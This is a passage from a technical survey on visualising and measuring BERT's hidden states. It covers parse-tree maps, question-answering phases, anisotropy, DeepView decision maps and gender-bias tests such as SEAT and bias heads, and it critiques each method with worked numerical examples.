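The result for random sentences is evidence against Coenen and colleagues' suggestion that tokens absorb meaning indiscriminately from all their neighbours, because the shift seems to require a sentence that uses the same word differently. Over 90% of the words also stayed closer to the right sense. However, the error rates may be understated because each sense's central point was the average of all its uses, apparently including the one being tested.

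### Maps of parse trees

The same study includes maps of single sentences. Each point is a word's hidden state, multiplied by Hewitt and Manning's probe matrix and then reduced to two dimensions with PCA. Lines join words linked in the parse tree. Dotted lines mark unlinked words whose positions before PCA were much closer together than expected.

Coenen and colleagues also prove that plain distances, unlike the squared ones in the probe, cannot exactly fit a tree that branches. Suppose a verb has three dependants, each one link from the verb and two links from the others. With plain distances, every two dependants would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three points. With squared distances, the verb can be at (0, 0, 0) and its dependants at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because the squared distance between any two dependants is then 2. Squared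 distances can fit any tree if there are enough dimensions. BERT only approximates this arrangement. The average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation, instead of being 1.

### One question, layer by layer

Another kind of map shows all the tokens of one text, with a separate plot for each layer. van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, made such maps for BERT models fine-tuned to find the answer to a question in a passage. They describe four phases:

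| Phase | Layers | "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" | "What is Emily afraid of?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Early | School words in one cluster, countries in another | Words on similar topics together |
| Entities and their attributes | Middle | "detention" with "schools" and the countries that use it | "Emily" with "wolf" |
| Question with supporting facts | Later | Question beside the sentence that contains the answer | Question beside "Wolves are afraid of cats" |
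| Answer | Last | "detention" apart from the rest | "cats" apart from the rest |

The first example comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. The second comes from bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles, and requires combining the facts that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of cats.

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *VisBERT*, turned the method into a web tool. Users choose or type in a question and a passage, then move a slider through the layers. Colours distinguish the question, the supporting facts, the predicted answer and the rest of the passage. The tool runs PCA separately for each layer, so a point can jump across the screen even if its distances to the other points have hardly changed. A label next to the slider also names the supposed phase, which may encourage users to see it.

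### How much evidence supports the phases?

van Aken and colleagues picked correct and incorrect predictions at random and report seeing the phases in all three of their datasets. But the paper illustrates the phases with only the two examples above, and leaves those from HotpotQA, the third dataset, to a supplement. It does not state how many maps they examined or how many showed the phases, so there is no way to tell how common the pattern is.

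They chose PCA over two other mapping methods because it showed the most distinct clusters. They then checked the clusters with k-means, an algorithm that divides the full vectors into a preset number of groups. They set this number to match the clusters on the map, so the check could not show whether the number was right.

Training also requires the last phase, because the classifier finds the start and end of the answer from the final hidden states, so the answer's tokens have to be distinguishable there. In the punishment example, the third phase may partly reflect shared words, because "common", "UK" and "Ireland" appear in both the question and the supporting sentence. The Emily example is better evidence, because four sentences in the passage contain "are afraid of" and the question's tokens lay with the right one. Tokens can also cluster because they belong to the same sentence, as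 they did on one map of layer 7.

The probes provide broader evidence than the maps because they cover whole datasets. Small neural networks were trained to predict five properties from each layer. Entity types became easy to predict first, while performance on references and relations between entities peaked later. Supporting facts were easiest to identify in the last layers. This order is consistent with the maps, but the stages overlap and do not divide clearly into four phases. In SQuAD, the supporting fact is by definition the sentence containing the answer, so this probe cannot separate the third phase from the fourth. Fine-tuning hardly changed the results for entities, references and relations, which suggests that the second phase comes more from pre-training than from training on question answering.

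Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, found a different order. They used integrated gradients to define each layer's role and concluded that the early layers focus on how the question and the passage interact. Both studies could be right, since gradients measure influence and maps show distance. If so, the map does not show when BERT starts to compare the question with the passage.

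In VisBERT, wrong answers often show recognisable patterns in the maps. When a wrong answer is of the right type, the question's tokens have often grouped with the wrong sentence. When it is of the wrong type, the tokens may stay in one cloud or in topic clusters through all the layers. A proper test of these patterns would use early-layer maps to predict which new answers will be wrong, then count how often the predictions are correct.

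### Vectors crowd into a narrow cone

Researchers who interpret these maps assume that closeness reflects similarity. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the hidden states of even two random words point in similar directions. If the directions were evenly spread, the average cosine similarity would be 0. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured 0.07 for BERT's initial vectors, 0.51 in layer 11 and 0.37 in layer 12. The vectors occupy a narrow cone, a property researchers call anisotropy.

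A cosine similarity of 0.6 between two uses of "good" in layer 11 is only slightly above the average for random words. Ethayarajh subtracted that average before interpreting any similarity, and uses of the same word still became less alike in higher layers. Words such as "the" and "of" varied most, although they have few distinct meanings. This suggests that BERT does not simply give each word one fixed vector per sense, and that vectors within a sense cluster on a map vary considerably.

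Ethayarajh also reports that, on average, a single fixed vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states. This figure does not fit the formula printed in the paper. If a word's vectors are about equally long and have an average cosine similarity of c, one direction must account for at least a fraction c of their total squared length. In BERT's upper layers, c is far above 5%. The calculation probably subtracted the word's average vector first, which removes much of what a fixed vector could capture.

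### A few coordinates dominate

Timkey and van Schijndel traced the cone to individual coordinates, meaning single entries of the hidden state. For two vectors u and v, coordinate i contributes

u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

to the cosine similarity. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the average similarity. In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate supplied 88%.

One large coordinate can hide the others. In an invented example, "good" is (2, 1, 10), "great" is (2, 1, 2) and "awful" is (−2, −1, 10). The first two coordinates separate praise from criticism, but the third is much larger for "good" and "awful".

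| Pair | Cosine similarity | Without the third coordinate | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, great | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| good, awful | 0.90 | −1.00 | −0.78 |

The original vectors make "good" look more similar to "awful" than to "great". Standardising subtracts each coordinate's average over many tokens and divides by its standard deviation. If the averages are 0, 0 and 8 and the standard deviations are 2, 1 and 4, the vectors become (1, 1, 0.5) for "good", (1, 1, −1.5) for "great" and (−1, −1, 0.5) for "awful". The third coordinate still affects the similarities but no longer dominates them.

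When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities between hidden states explained only about 5% of the variation in the original ones. Standardising the coordinates made similarities agree better with human ratings of word pairs, except in BERT's early layers. The last layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, so the way researchers measured similarity had caused much of the apparent loss of word meaning near the end of the network.

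Large coordinates may distort maps less than they distort cosine scores. PCA ignores any coordinate that has the same value for every token, and so do t-SNE and UMAP when they use ordinary (Euclidean) distances. A large coordinate that varies a lot still distorts the map. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the most variable coordinate, the new distances between tokens explained 99% of the variation in the original distances in BERT's last layer, but only 43% in layer 11 and 57% in RoBERTa's last layer. Such coordinates often separate full stops or the first token from everything else. This may be why the first token stood apart in most layers when van Aken and colleagues mapped GPT-2, and they had to leave it out.

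These coordinates do affect BERT's predictions, though. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) identified two in BERT-base, numbers 308 and 381 (counting from 0), and traced them to unusually large parameters in the normalisation step at the end of each layer. Setting these to zero in every layer changed only 48 parameters out of 110 million, but raised the error in predicting masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In a fine-tuned model, disabling coordinates 308 and 381 lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 20.8 points from 92.5%. Disabling them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.7 points, so the model can learn to manage without them.

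Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity have less influence on predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. They disabled coordinates in only one layer at a time, which may explain the difference. Kovaleva and colleagues also found little harm when they disabled the two coordinates only in the last layer. Standardising vectors for a map is therefore reasonable, but deleting the coordinates from the model is not.

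*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) finds transformers more anisotropic than state-space models, a rival design, and notes differences between transformers as well. Newer models such as ModernBERT therefore need their own baselines instead of BERT's average for random words. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that on anisotropic encoders, the measures that beat cosine similarity limit the influence of a few coordinates, for example by comparing ranks instead of values. A perfectly even spread of directions may not be desirable, because *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites work showing that it can conflict with clustering and linear classification.

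### Measuring shape without a map

*BERTops* (Chauhan and Kaul, 2022) measures the shape of a cloud of hidden states without flattening it. It uses persistent homology, which places a ball around every point and grows all the balls together. The balls merge into connected pieces, which can enclose holes that later fill up. For four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, the balls touch at a radius of 1 and enclose a hole, which closes at a radius of about 1.41. Pieces and holes that last over a wide range of radii indicate real structure, while short-lived ones count as noise.

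A piece or hole that appears at radius b and disappears at radius d contributes

((d − b)/D)^p × ((b + d)/2D)^q

to the score, where D is the largest d in the data. Chauhan and Kaul average the contributions, using 2 and 3 as values for p and q. With both set to 2, the hole in the square contributes 0.06. Compact groups of points have low scores, and widely spread ones have high scores.

They applied the score to the final [CLS] vectors of fine-tuned BERT models, one class at a time. On SST-2, holes among the negative reviews appeared over a wider range of radii than holes among the positive ones. This supports the impression from a t-SNE map that the negative reviews are more spread out, which the map alone could not establish.

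Across ten datasets, lower scores went with higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.515, compared with −0.442 for a measure based on the silhouette score. With only ten datasets, the first correlation is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and swapping two neighbouring datasets in one ranking could close the gap between the measures. The correlation across individual classes was stronger (−0.685), but classes from the same dataset are not independent. The score also correlated with the success rates of six kinds of attack on the models (0.32 to 0.72), but this comparison used the same ten datasets.

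## Can a map show how a classifier decides?

The maps in the previous section place hidden states by similarity alone, without using the classifier's predictions. Colouring the points by predicted label still leaves the space between them blank, so a reader cannot see where the prediction would change. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, developed a way to fill in that space for image classifiers, and Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs*, adapted it to BERT. The method has four steps:

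1. UMAP places the texts on a plane, using a distance that also counts changes in the classifier's output.
2. The program lays a fine grid over the plane and calculates a vector in the original space for every grid position.
3. The classifier predicts a label for each of these vectors.
4. The program colours each grid position by its predicted label, more strongly where the classifier is more certain.

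For BERT, the original space is the space of [CLS] vectors. Each dot on the map is one text, coloured by its true label. A larger circle around a dot marks a text whose predicted label differs from the background.

### A distance that includes the predictions

The distance between two [CLS] vectors x and y is

d(x, y) = Σ_{i=1..n} [(1 − λ) · d_JS(f(p_{i−1}), f(p_i)) + λ · d_S(p_{i−1}, p_i)]

where

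- p_0 to p_n are evenly spaced points on the straight line from x to y;
- f gives the classifier's probabilities for the labels;
- d_S is an ordinary distance that ignores the classifier (Roberts and colleagues use cosine distance, normally 1 minus the cosine similarity);
- λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts.

The Jensen-Shannon distance d_JS compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, with their average m:

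d_JS(p, q) = √((KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m))/2), with KL(p‖m) = Σ p log(p/m)

Suppose two reviews have a cosine distance of 0.1, λ is 0.8, and there is only one step. If the classifier gives both reviews the same probabilities, d_JS is zero and the distance is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If it gives 0.9 and 0.1 for one review and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, m is 0.5 and 0.5. Each KL term is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37, so d_JS is 0.61, and the distance is 0.2 × 0.61 + 0.08 = 0.20.

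| Pair with a cosine distance of 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Opposite predictions (0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

At λ = 0, two reviews with the same prediction can have a distance of zero no matter how different they are, so Schulz and colleagues keep some of the ordinary distance.

Intermediate steps matter when the classifier has an irregular boundary. Suppose both reviews are rated 0.9 positive, but the point halfway between them is rated 0.1. With one step, the measured change in prediction is zero. With two steps, the prediction changes twice, which adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.24 to the distance. The map can then separate two positive regions when a negative region lies between them.

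Cosine distance creates a problem here that Roberts and colleagues don't discuss. For small angles, it grows with the square of the angle, so the distances between successive points on a straight line add up to less than the distance between its ends, whereas Euclidean distances add up exactly. Dividing the line between the two reviews into five steps would reduce the cosine total from 0.10 to about 0.02, while the classifier's part would not shrink. The pair with opposite predictions would then be more than eight times as far apart as the pair with the same prediction, compared with two and a half times for a single step. A λ of 0.8 can therefore give the classifier much more influence than it appears to, depending on the number of steps, which they do not report.

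### How much do the predictions shape the map?

Roberts and colleagues tested DeepView on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language classification tasks that includes SST-2 and MNLI. They compared three kinds of model. The frozen encoder is pretrained BERT with its parameters fixed and a new classifier trained on top. The second is fine-tuned on one task, and the multi-task encoder is fine-tuned on all seven together, with a separate classifier for each.

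For each task, they mapped 250 texts that the classifier had not seen in training. They then predicted the model's label for each text from its five nearest neighbours on the map. The share of wrong predictions is the neighbour error:

| Encoder | λ = 1 (cosine only) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | λ = 0 (predictions only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 27% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned on one task | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
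| Multi-task | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first column is the most informative about the encoders, because at λ = 1 the predictions do not influence where the points go. After fine-tuning, nearly all neighbours share a predicted label. In the frozen encoder they often don't, even though its classifier reached 80% accuracy on SST-2 (compared with 92% after fine-tuning). The frozen [CLS] vectors must therefore contain information about sentiment, but this information has little effect on which vectors are closest. Fine-tuning rearranges the vectors so that the distances between them depend much more on the label.

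Cosine distance may account for part of the 27%. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few large coordinates can dominate cosine similarity in pretrained BERT. Those coordinates may have little to do with sentiment. Standardising the coordinates before drawing the map would show how much of the error remains.

The frozen average covers only four tasks, because Roberts and colleagues left out those where the classifier did no better than chance. Errors ranged from 10% on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, to 37% on SST-2. MRPC, an omitted paraphrase task, shows a weakness of the measure. The frozen model had no neighbour errors there at any λ, apparently because it gave every pair of sentences the same label.

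The results below λ = 1 are also partly circular, because the predictions help to place the points and the score then measures whether neighbouring points have the same prediction. Even a classifier with random weights could score well, since it would still divide the vectors into groups and the distance formula would push those groups apart. The fall from 27% to 2% shows that DeepView displays the classifier's predictions as intended, but it is not evidence that the frozen encoder separates praise from criticism.

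The same applies to the original image results. On a set of photographs with ten classes, predicting the model's label for each image from its neighbours on the map was correct for 18.3% of images with ordinary UMAP and 96.3% with DeepView. As with other supervised maps, retraining on shuffled labels would show how much of this order comes from the method.

Schulz and colleagues choose the largest λ that keeps the neighbour error low, which preserves as much of the ordinary distance as possible. Roberts and colleagues accordingly use λ = 1 for fine-tuned models, so the predictions affect only the background of those maps. They use λ = 0.8 for frozen models.

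### Do two models arrange texts in the same way?

Roberts and colleagues also used the shared nearest neighbours score to compare pairs of maps from different models, computing it for every number of neighbours k. The score averaged over all k is 0.5 for two unrelated maps and 1 for maps with identical neighbours. A local version averages only up to the k where the overlap exceeds chance by the most.

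On SST-2, the fine-tuned and multi-task models were the most similar pair, with an overall score of 0.69 and a local score of 0.5. The frozen encoder's local scores against these two models at λ = 1 were only 0.08 and 0.00. Comparing the full vectors gave similar curves, so the differences do not come from reducing the vectors to two dimensions.

They propose this as a way to compare the classification strategies of two models, but agreement on the labels alone could produce the same scores. Suppose that two models divide the texts into the same two equal halves, keep the halves apart, and arrange the texts within each half at random. As k rises to half the number of texts, the shared proportion rises steadily from 0 to 1, which gives the published local score of 0.5. For larger k, the proportion dips to about 0.83 and then returns to 1, which gives the published overall score of 0.69.

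Both models were over 90% accurate on SST-2, so they must agree on most labels. Real maps are less tidy than this example, and some similarity within each label may be offsetting disagreements about the labels, but the published scores don't show that such similarity exists. Comparing neighbours only among texts with the same predicted label would better test whether the models organise reviews in similar ways.

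### From a map to an experiment

The multi-task model provides the best example of how to use such a map. RTE, like MNLI, tests whether one sentence follows from another. BERT was 68% accurate on RTE after fine-tuning on that task alone, but 76% after training on all seven tasks. Roberts and colleagues used DeepView to look for the task that had helped.

They built a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the multi-task encoder's [CLS] vectors to identify which dataset a text comes from, and drew a DeepView map of it. Many datasets had clearly separate regions, although nobody had trained the encoder to distinguish them. But RTE and MNLI seemed to overlap, especially in the background colours.

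Next, they checked this impression with a confusion matrix, which counts how often a classifier mistakes each class for each other one. The classifier confused RTE and MNLI most often. This suggested that training on MNLI might help with RTE, so they froze an encoder fine-tuned only on MNLI and trained a new classifier on top of it for RTE. It reached 76% accuracy, the same as the multi-task model, compared with 56% when the frozen encoder had only been pre-trained.

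The final result does not depend on the map, so it would hold even if the overlap were an artefact of UMAP. De Bodt and colleagues recommend using maps this way.

The experiment is weaker evidence that overlap on a map predicts which tasks help each other. Roberts and colleagues did not try encoders fine-tuned on the other five tasks, some of which might also have raised the RTE score. The descriptions of RTE and MNLI also make them an obvious pair to try. The gain is somewhat uncertain, since RTE's standard validation set has only 277 sentence pairs. If the accuracies come from that set, the improvement is about 22 more pairs classified correctly.

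### What the background colours mean

To colour an empty part of the map, DeepView computes a vector for it by averaging learned vectors, giving more weight to those with nearby positions on the map. With an image classifier, people can look at the resulting picture and judge whether the predicted label makes sense. But BERT has no standard way of turning a [CLS] vector back into a sentence, and a point between two such vectors need not correspond to any sentence. So a blue patch between two reviews shows how the classifier would label a vector that the encoder might never produce.

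The map also covers only the final step, from the [CLS] vector to the label. If an earlier layer processes "not good" incorrectly, the review may appear deep inside the positive region, and the map won't show what went wrong.

Schulz and colleagues tested the background by comparing it with the model's predictions for real images. For the photographs, the background matched the predictions for 99.5% of the images used to fit the mapping back to the original space, but for only 83.3% of other images. On Roberts and colleagues' BERT maps, the average disagreement was 3% or less at λ = 0.8. These checks can only cover positions that correspond to a real image or text.

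A more general limitation is that the plane corresponds to a two-dimensional surface in the original space. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, found this in DeepView and two other methods. The map shows the real boundary only where it crosses this surface, and leaves out how the classifier behaves elsewhere.

The sheet can also give the boundary a false shape. Suppose a classifier labels a vector positive whenever its first entry is above zero, so the real boundary is flat. If three neighbouring positions on the map correspond to vectors with first entries of 1, −1 and 1, the map will show a negative strip between two positive areas. In *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea report this kind of error on a small dataset of flower measurements. DeepView drew complex boundaries for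 classifiers whose real boundaries were smooth or flat. They call this "clearly misleading" and recommend smoother methods. However, DeepView's sheet stays closer to the data than those of the two methods it was compared with in the earlier study, so it may be more reliable near the points.

This criticism applies to BERT. The classifier in Roberts and colleagues' fine-tuned models is a single linear layer. If that layer acts directly on the mapped [CLS] vectors, the real boundary between two labels is flat, and any bends or islands on the map come from the sheet. Most of the frozen encoders have classifiers with several layers, so their real boundaries can curve, and the map alone cannot show which bends are real.

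DeepView is also slow on large collections because it compares every pair of texts, which means 31,125 pairs for 250 texts and about 12.5 million for 5,000. *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (Wang, Machado and Telea, 2023) advises against DeepView when users need speed on large datasets or a smooth map.

### Later alternatives

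*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets users move the sheet. A trained network stores the information the map loses as 16 extra numbers per item. A user can pick a position on the map and use a slider to pull the corresponding part of the sheet towards a chosen real item. The method was demonstrated on images, but it could also help with BERT. If an island on the map disappeared when the user moved the sheet slightly closer to a real review, that island would be a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour.

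*ShapDBM* (2026) instead draws the map from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. Its reconstructions of photographs were slightly less faithful than those from a map of the raw data. *ShapDBM* dismisses this because the map is meant to show the model's behaviour, not the data. This argument is only partly convincing because the background colours depend on the reconstructed inputs. If these look unlike any real photograph, the colours show how the model classifies inputs it may never receive.

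Researchers can also measure closeness to the boundary without inventing any inputs. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that write text, using the squared difference between the log-probabilities of the two most likely outputs, which is zero on the boundary. These models have too many possible outputs to check, so the paper estimates the value from a sample. With a two-label BERT classifier, the calculation is exact. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 4.83, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.04.

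For a linear classifier, the distance from a [CLS] vector to the flat boundary is also easy to calculate:

distance = |s₁ − s₂| / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two labels and w₁ and w₂ are their rows of weights. The film review in the first section had invented scores of 2.1 and −1.4, a difference of 3.5. If the difference between the two rows has a length of 0.7, the review's vector would have to move a distance of 5 before the label changed. Sorting reviews by this distance produces a list of the ones closest to the boundary, and a person can read every text on it.

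## What can these views reveal about social bias?

Suppose a company fine-tunes BERT to choose which job applicants to interview. "The model has a gender bias" could then mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The hidden states contain the applicant's gender | A probe that predicts gender in new texts better than suitable baselines do |
| The decision depends on gender | A change in the decision when only the gender in the application changes |
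| The system treats women worse | Decisions and error rates for real women and men, and what follows from them |

One of these claims can be true without the others. An encoder has to represent gender to work out whom "she" refers to, which harms nobody. There may be good reason for a medical classifier's output to depend on a patient's sex. And an interview model that ignores every pronoun can still turn down more qualified women than qualified men, for example by marking applicants down for career breaks.

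### A pronoun in BertViz

Vig uses BertViz to look for gender bias in GPT-2 small, a decoder, rather than in BERT. The two prompts were "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and the same text ending in "He". In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". The text GPT-2 generated next fitted this pattern, as "She" answered the question like the nurse would and "He" asked about a heart attack like the doctor would. Vig concludes only that the model may encode gender bias.

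Only the pronoun differs between the prompts, so it must cause the change in attention. The example doesn't show that the head's attention reflects a stereotype about jobs, because the nurse is also the person being asked. Reversing the roles ("The nurse asked the doctor a question") would help separate the effect of the job from the effect of the role. Switching the head off would show whether it influences the text that follows. The absence of an attention line would prove little, since Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT to use gender words while giving them almost no attention weight.

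### Gender as a direction

Many researchers treat gender as a direction in the space of hidden states. The simplest way to find this direction is to subtract the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and scale the result to length 1. With the invented vectors (3, 1) for "she" and (1, 1) for "he", the direction is (1, 0). A word's projection is the dot product of its vector with this direction.

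| Word | Vector | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2.5, 4.0) | 2.5 |
| hairdresser | (2.6, 3.8) | 2.6 |
| engineer | (1.4, 1.0) | 1.4 |
| plumber | (1.3, 1.2) | 1.3 |

"She" has a projection of 3 and "he" has a projection of 1. "Nurse" and "hairdresser" lie on the "she" side of the midpoint, 2. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) report in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* that researchers agree one direction is enough for binary gender, but that it is unclear whether this holds for other group attributes.

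May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, turned this kind of comparison into a test called SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test. It inserts words into bland sentences such as "This is a nurse." and compares the sentence vectors. For a sentence w and two sets of sentences A and B, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean_{a∈A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b∈B} cos(w, b)

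For two target sets X and Y, the effect size is

d = [mean_{x∈X} s(x, A, B) − mean_{y∈Y} s(y, A, B)] / std_{w∈X∪Y} s(w, A, B)

In this invented example, A holds sentences about women, B holds sentences about men, X holds the first two rows, and Y holds the last two.

| Sentence | Average cosine with A | Average cosine with B | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is a nurse. | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| This is a hairdresser. | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
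| This is an engineer. | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.02 |
| This is a plumber. | 0.79 | 0.85 | −0.06 |

The two means are 0.04 and −0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.0447, so d = 0.08/0.0447 = 1.79. The largest possible value is 2. A large effect size means that the two target sets hardly overlap, but the vectors may differ only slightly, since d would still be 1.79 if every s were ten times smaller.

SEAT also includes a significance test, which divides the target sentences between X and Y in other ways and counts how often the association is stronger. There are only six ways to divide four sentences equally between X and Y, so even the strongest possible result could easily be due to chance. The published tests use longer lists.

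### Why SEAT gives different answers for BERT

May and colleagues found little evidence of bias in BERT-large. On sentences testing whether male names are associated with careers and female names with family, the effect size (d) was 0.08, compared with 1.74 for averaged word vectors from an older method. A test about women engineers and competence had an effect size of 1.17, but the result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

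May and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence, and they found signs that it is unreliable. A test linking men with mathematics and women with the arts gave BERT a p-value of 0.00001, while the same test with science in place of mathematics gave 0.14. If the vectors represented "male" and "scientific" as coherent concepts, the two results should have been similar. They suggest that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for such encoders, and Timkey and van Schijndel's finding about dominant coordinates gives this some support.

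The choice of vector also matters. May and colleagues used the [CLS] vector of a BERT without fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues say this vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, applied the same effect-size formula to BERT-base, but used the final hidden states of individual words, averaged over many contexts in news commentary. They compared gender words with words such as "emotional" and found an effect size of 1.35. The two studies also differ in model size and word lists, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither 0.08 nor 1.35 is a definitive measure of BERT's gender bias.

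### Bias heads

Yang and colleagues used their score to look for the attention heads responsible. They multiplied each head's output by a number m, normally 1, and calculated how fast the absolute effect size changes with m:

b = ∂|d|/∂m

A positive b indicates that turning the head down slightly would reduce the measured bias. Switching off a head with b = 0.05, for instance, would lower |d| by roughly 0.05 if the effect stayed proportional. Most of BERT-base's 144 heads had values near zero, and the 45 with positive values were spread across all layers.

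To check what these heads do, Yang and colleagues collected 500 sentences from a Reddit forum, each containing a gender word and a stereotypical word. They compared the attention between the two words before and after swapping the gender word. In one example, the rescaled attention weight from "emotional" was 0.0167 to "women" and 0.0073 to "men". Across the sentences, heads with positive scores gave significantly more weight to the original gender word than to its replacement, while heads with negative scores did not. A similar experiment on race gave a similar result.

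This is better evidence than a single picture. But it measures attention weights rather than predictions, so it doesn't show that any decision would change. The original sentences may also be more familiar English than the altered ones, although the negative-score heads partly control for that.

Yang and colleagues then switched heads off. Pseudo-perplexity measures how badly BERT predicts masked words, so lower is better.

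| Heads switched off | SEAT effect size | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest bias scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 with the lowest bias scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

The heads affect the SEAT score in the expected direction, but removing the top three lowers it by only 10%. Because the heads were also selected using SEAT, a lower score is not independent evidence that they cause bias.

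Yang and colleagues therefore used a second measure, based on BERT's predictions for a masked pronoun. They divided the probability of "she" in a sentence such as "___ is emotional" by its probability when "emotional" is also masked. They did the same for "he", then subtracted the logarithm of the second ratio from that of the first. If revealing "emotional" raises the probability of "she" from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers that of "he" from 0.3 to 0.1, the score is ln 2 − ln(1/3) = 1.79. This measure is closer to a test of dependence because it uses BERT's predictions, though only those for masked words.

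Switching off between 10 and 45 heads lowered this score in 20 of 24 comparisons across three stereotypes. Removing the top 10 heads reduced the mathematics score from 1.23 to 0.86 but left the career score at 1.39, and removing all 45 raised the career score to 1.57. The results don't include the three-head version. They also don't include a test of switching off random heads, so part of the fall may come from general damage to the model.

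Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, shows how serious these gaps can be. Alam examines a method that scores heads by comparing answers labelled fair or unfair, in two decoders, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen, the head scores correlated at −0.95 with scores based only on answer length, which suggested that the method was detecting length. Alam then used new prompts to produce the missing combinations, long unfair answers and short fair ones. Length explained only 1% of the variation in the score among answers to the prompt for short replies, while the prompt alone explained 64% across all the answers.

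The score still could not be tied to bias. In the short answers, the label "unfair" coincided almost perfectly with the mention of a social group, partly because the labelling rule looked for group names. Switching off the selected heads did not reduce unfair answers in any usable test. One apparent fall of 12.7 percentage points came from a damaged model, and 31% of its answers could not be classified.

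These results don't transfer directly to BERT, where Yang and colleagues used a different score. Alam credits them with two checks that later studies dropped: switching off the lowest-scoring heads and using a second measure. But Yang and colleagues report only one figure for each random condition. In Alam's experiment on Qwen, removing random sets of ten heads from matching layers produced unfairness rates from 64% to 100%, compared with 76% when no heads were removed. The difference between 1.21 and a single random result of 1.36 is therefore hard to judge without knowing how much random results vary in BERT.

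### A map of occupations

Maps can show many words at once. Dusi, in the doctoral thesis *Analysis and Detection of Social Biases in Deep Neural Language Models*, describes a method for placing occupations on a map of gender:

1. BERT processes each word in several template sentences, and the program averages the word's final hidden states.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate 51 female words, such as "queen", from 51 male words, such as "king".
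3. The program keeps the 50 of the 768 entries to which the classifier gives the largest weights.
4. PCA finds two directions from these entries of the gender words, and the program projects the occupations onto the same directions.

"Nurse" and "hairdresser" lie on one side of the map and "engineer" on the other. Across 60 occupations, horizontal position correlated at 0.56 with the share of women in the job, compared with 0.24 for the better axis of an ordinary PCA map. The method does not use employment figures to place the words, so this correlation is not circular.

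However, the map is designed to contrast male and female words. Every word has a position on it, even words that have nothing to do with gender, so a word's position alone does not show that BERT associates it with women or men. The number of entries to keep also needs tuning, and if Dusi chose 50 because it gave the clearest map, the comparison with PCA is too favourable. As with other supervised maps, a run with shuffled labels would be a useful check.

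BERT's predictions of "he" or "she" for a masked pronoun have a correlation of 0.59 with the same employment figures. The map is therefore no better than this simpler test, though it also lets a reader look for unexpected words. Agreement with employment figures is not necessarily a fault. If most nurses are women, a model that has learned this reflects the population accurately, but it will make mistakes about male nurses if it treats every nurse as a woman.

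Dusi also measures the association without a map, by applying a gender classifier to the occupations. These are the average counts for BERT:

| Occupations | Classified as female | Classified as male |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with the most women | 16.6 | 13.4 |
| 30 with the fewest women | 7.1 | 22.9 |

Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, is 0.32 here. Dusi treats values below 0.20 as not statistically significant, but significance also depends on the number of words. A comparison of 473 high-paid and low-paid jobs gave only 0.128 for BERT. The chi-squared value is then 473 × 0.128² = 7.8, well above the usual threshold of 3.8, so the association with pay is weak but probably not due to chance.

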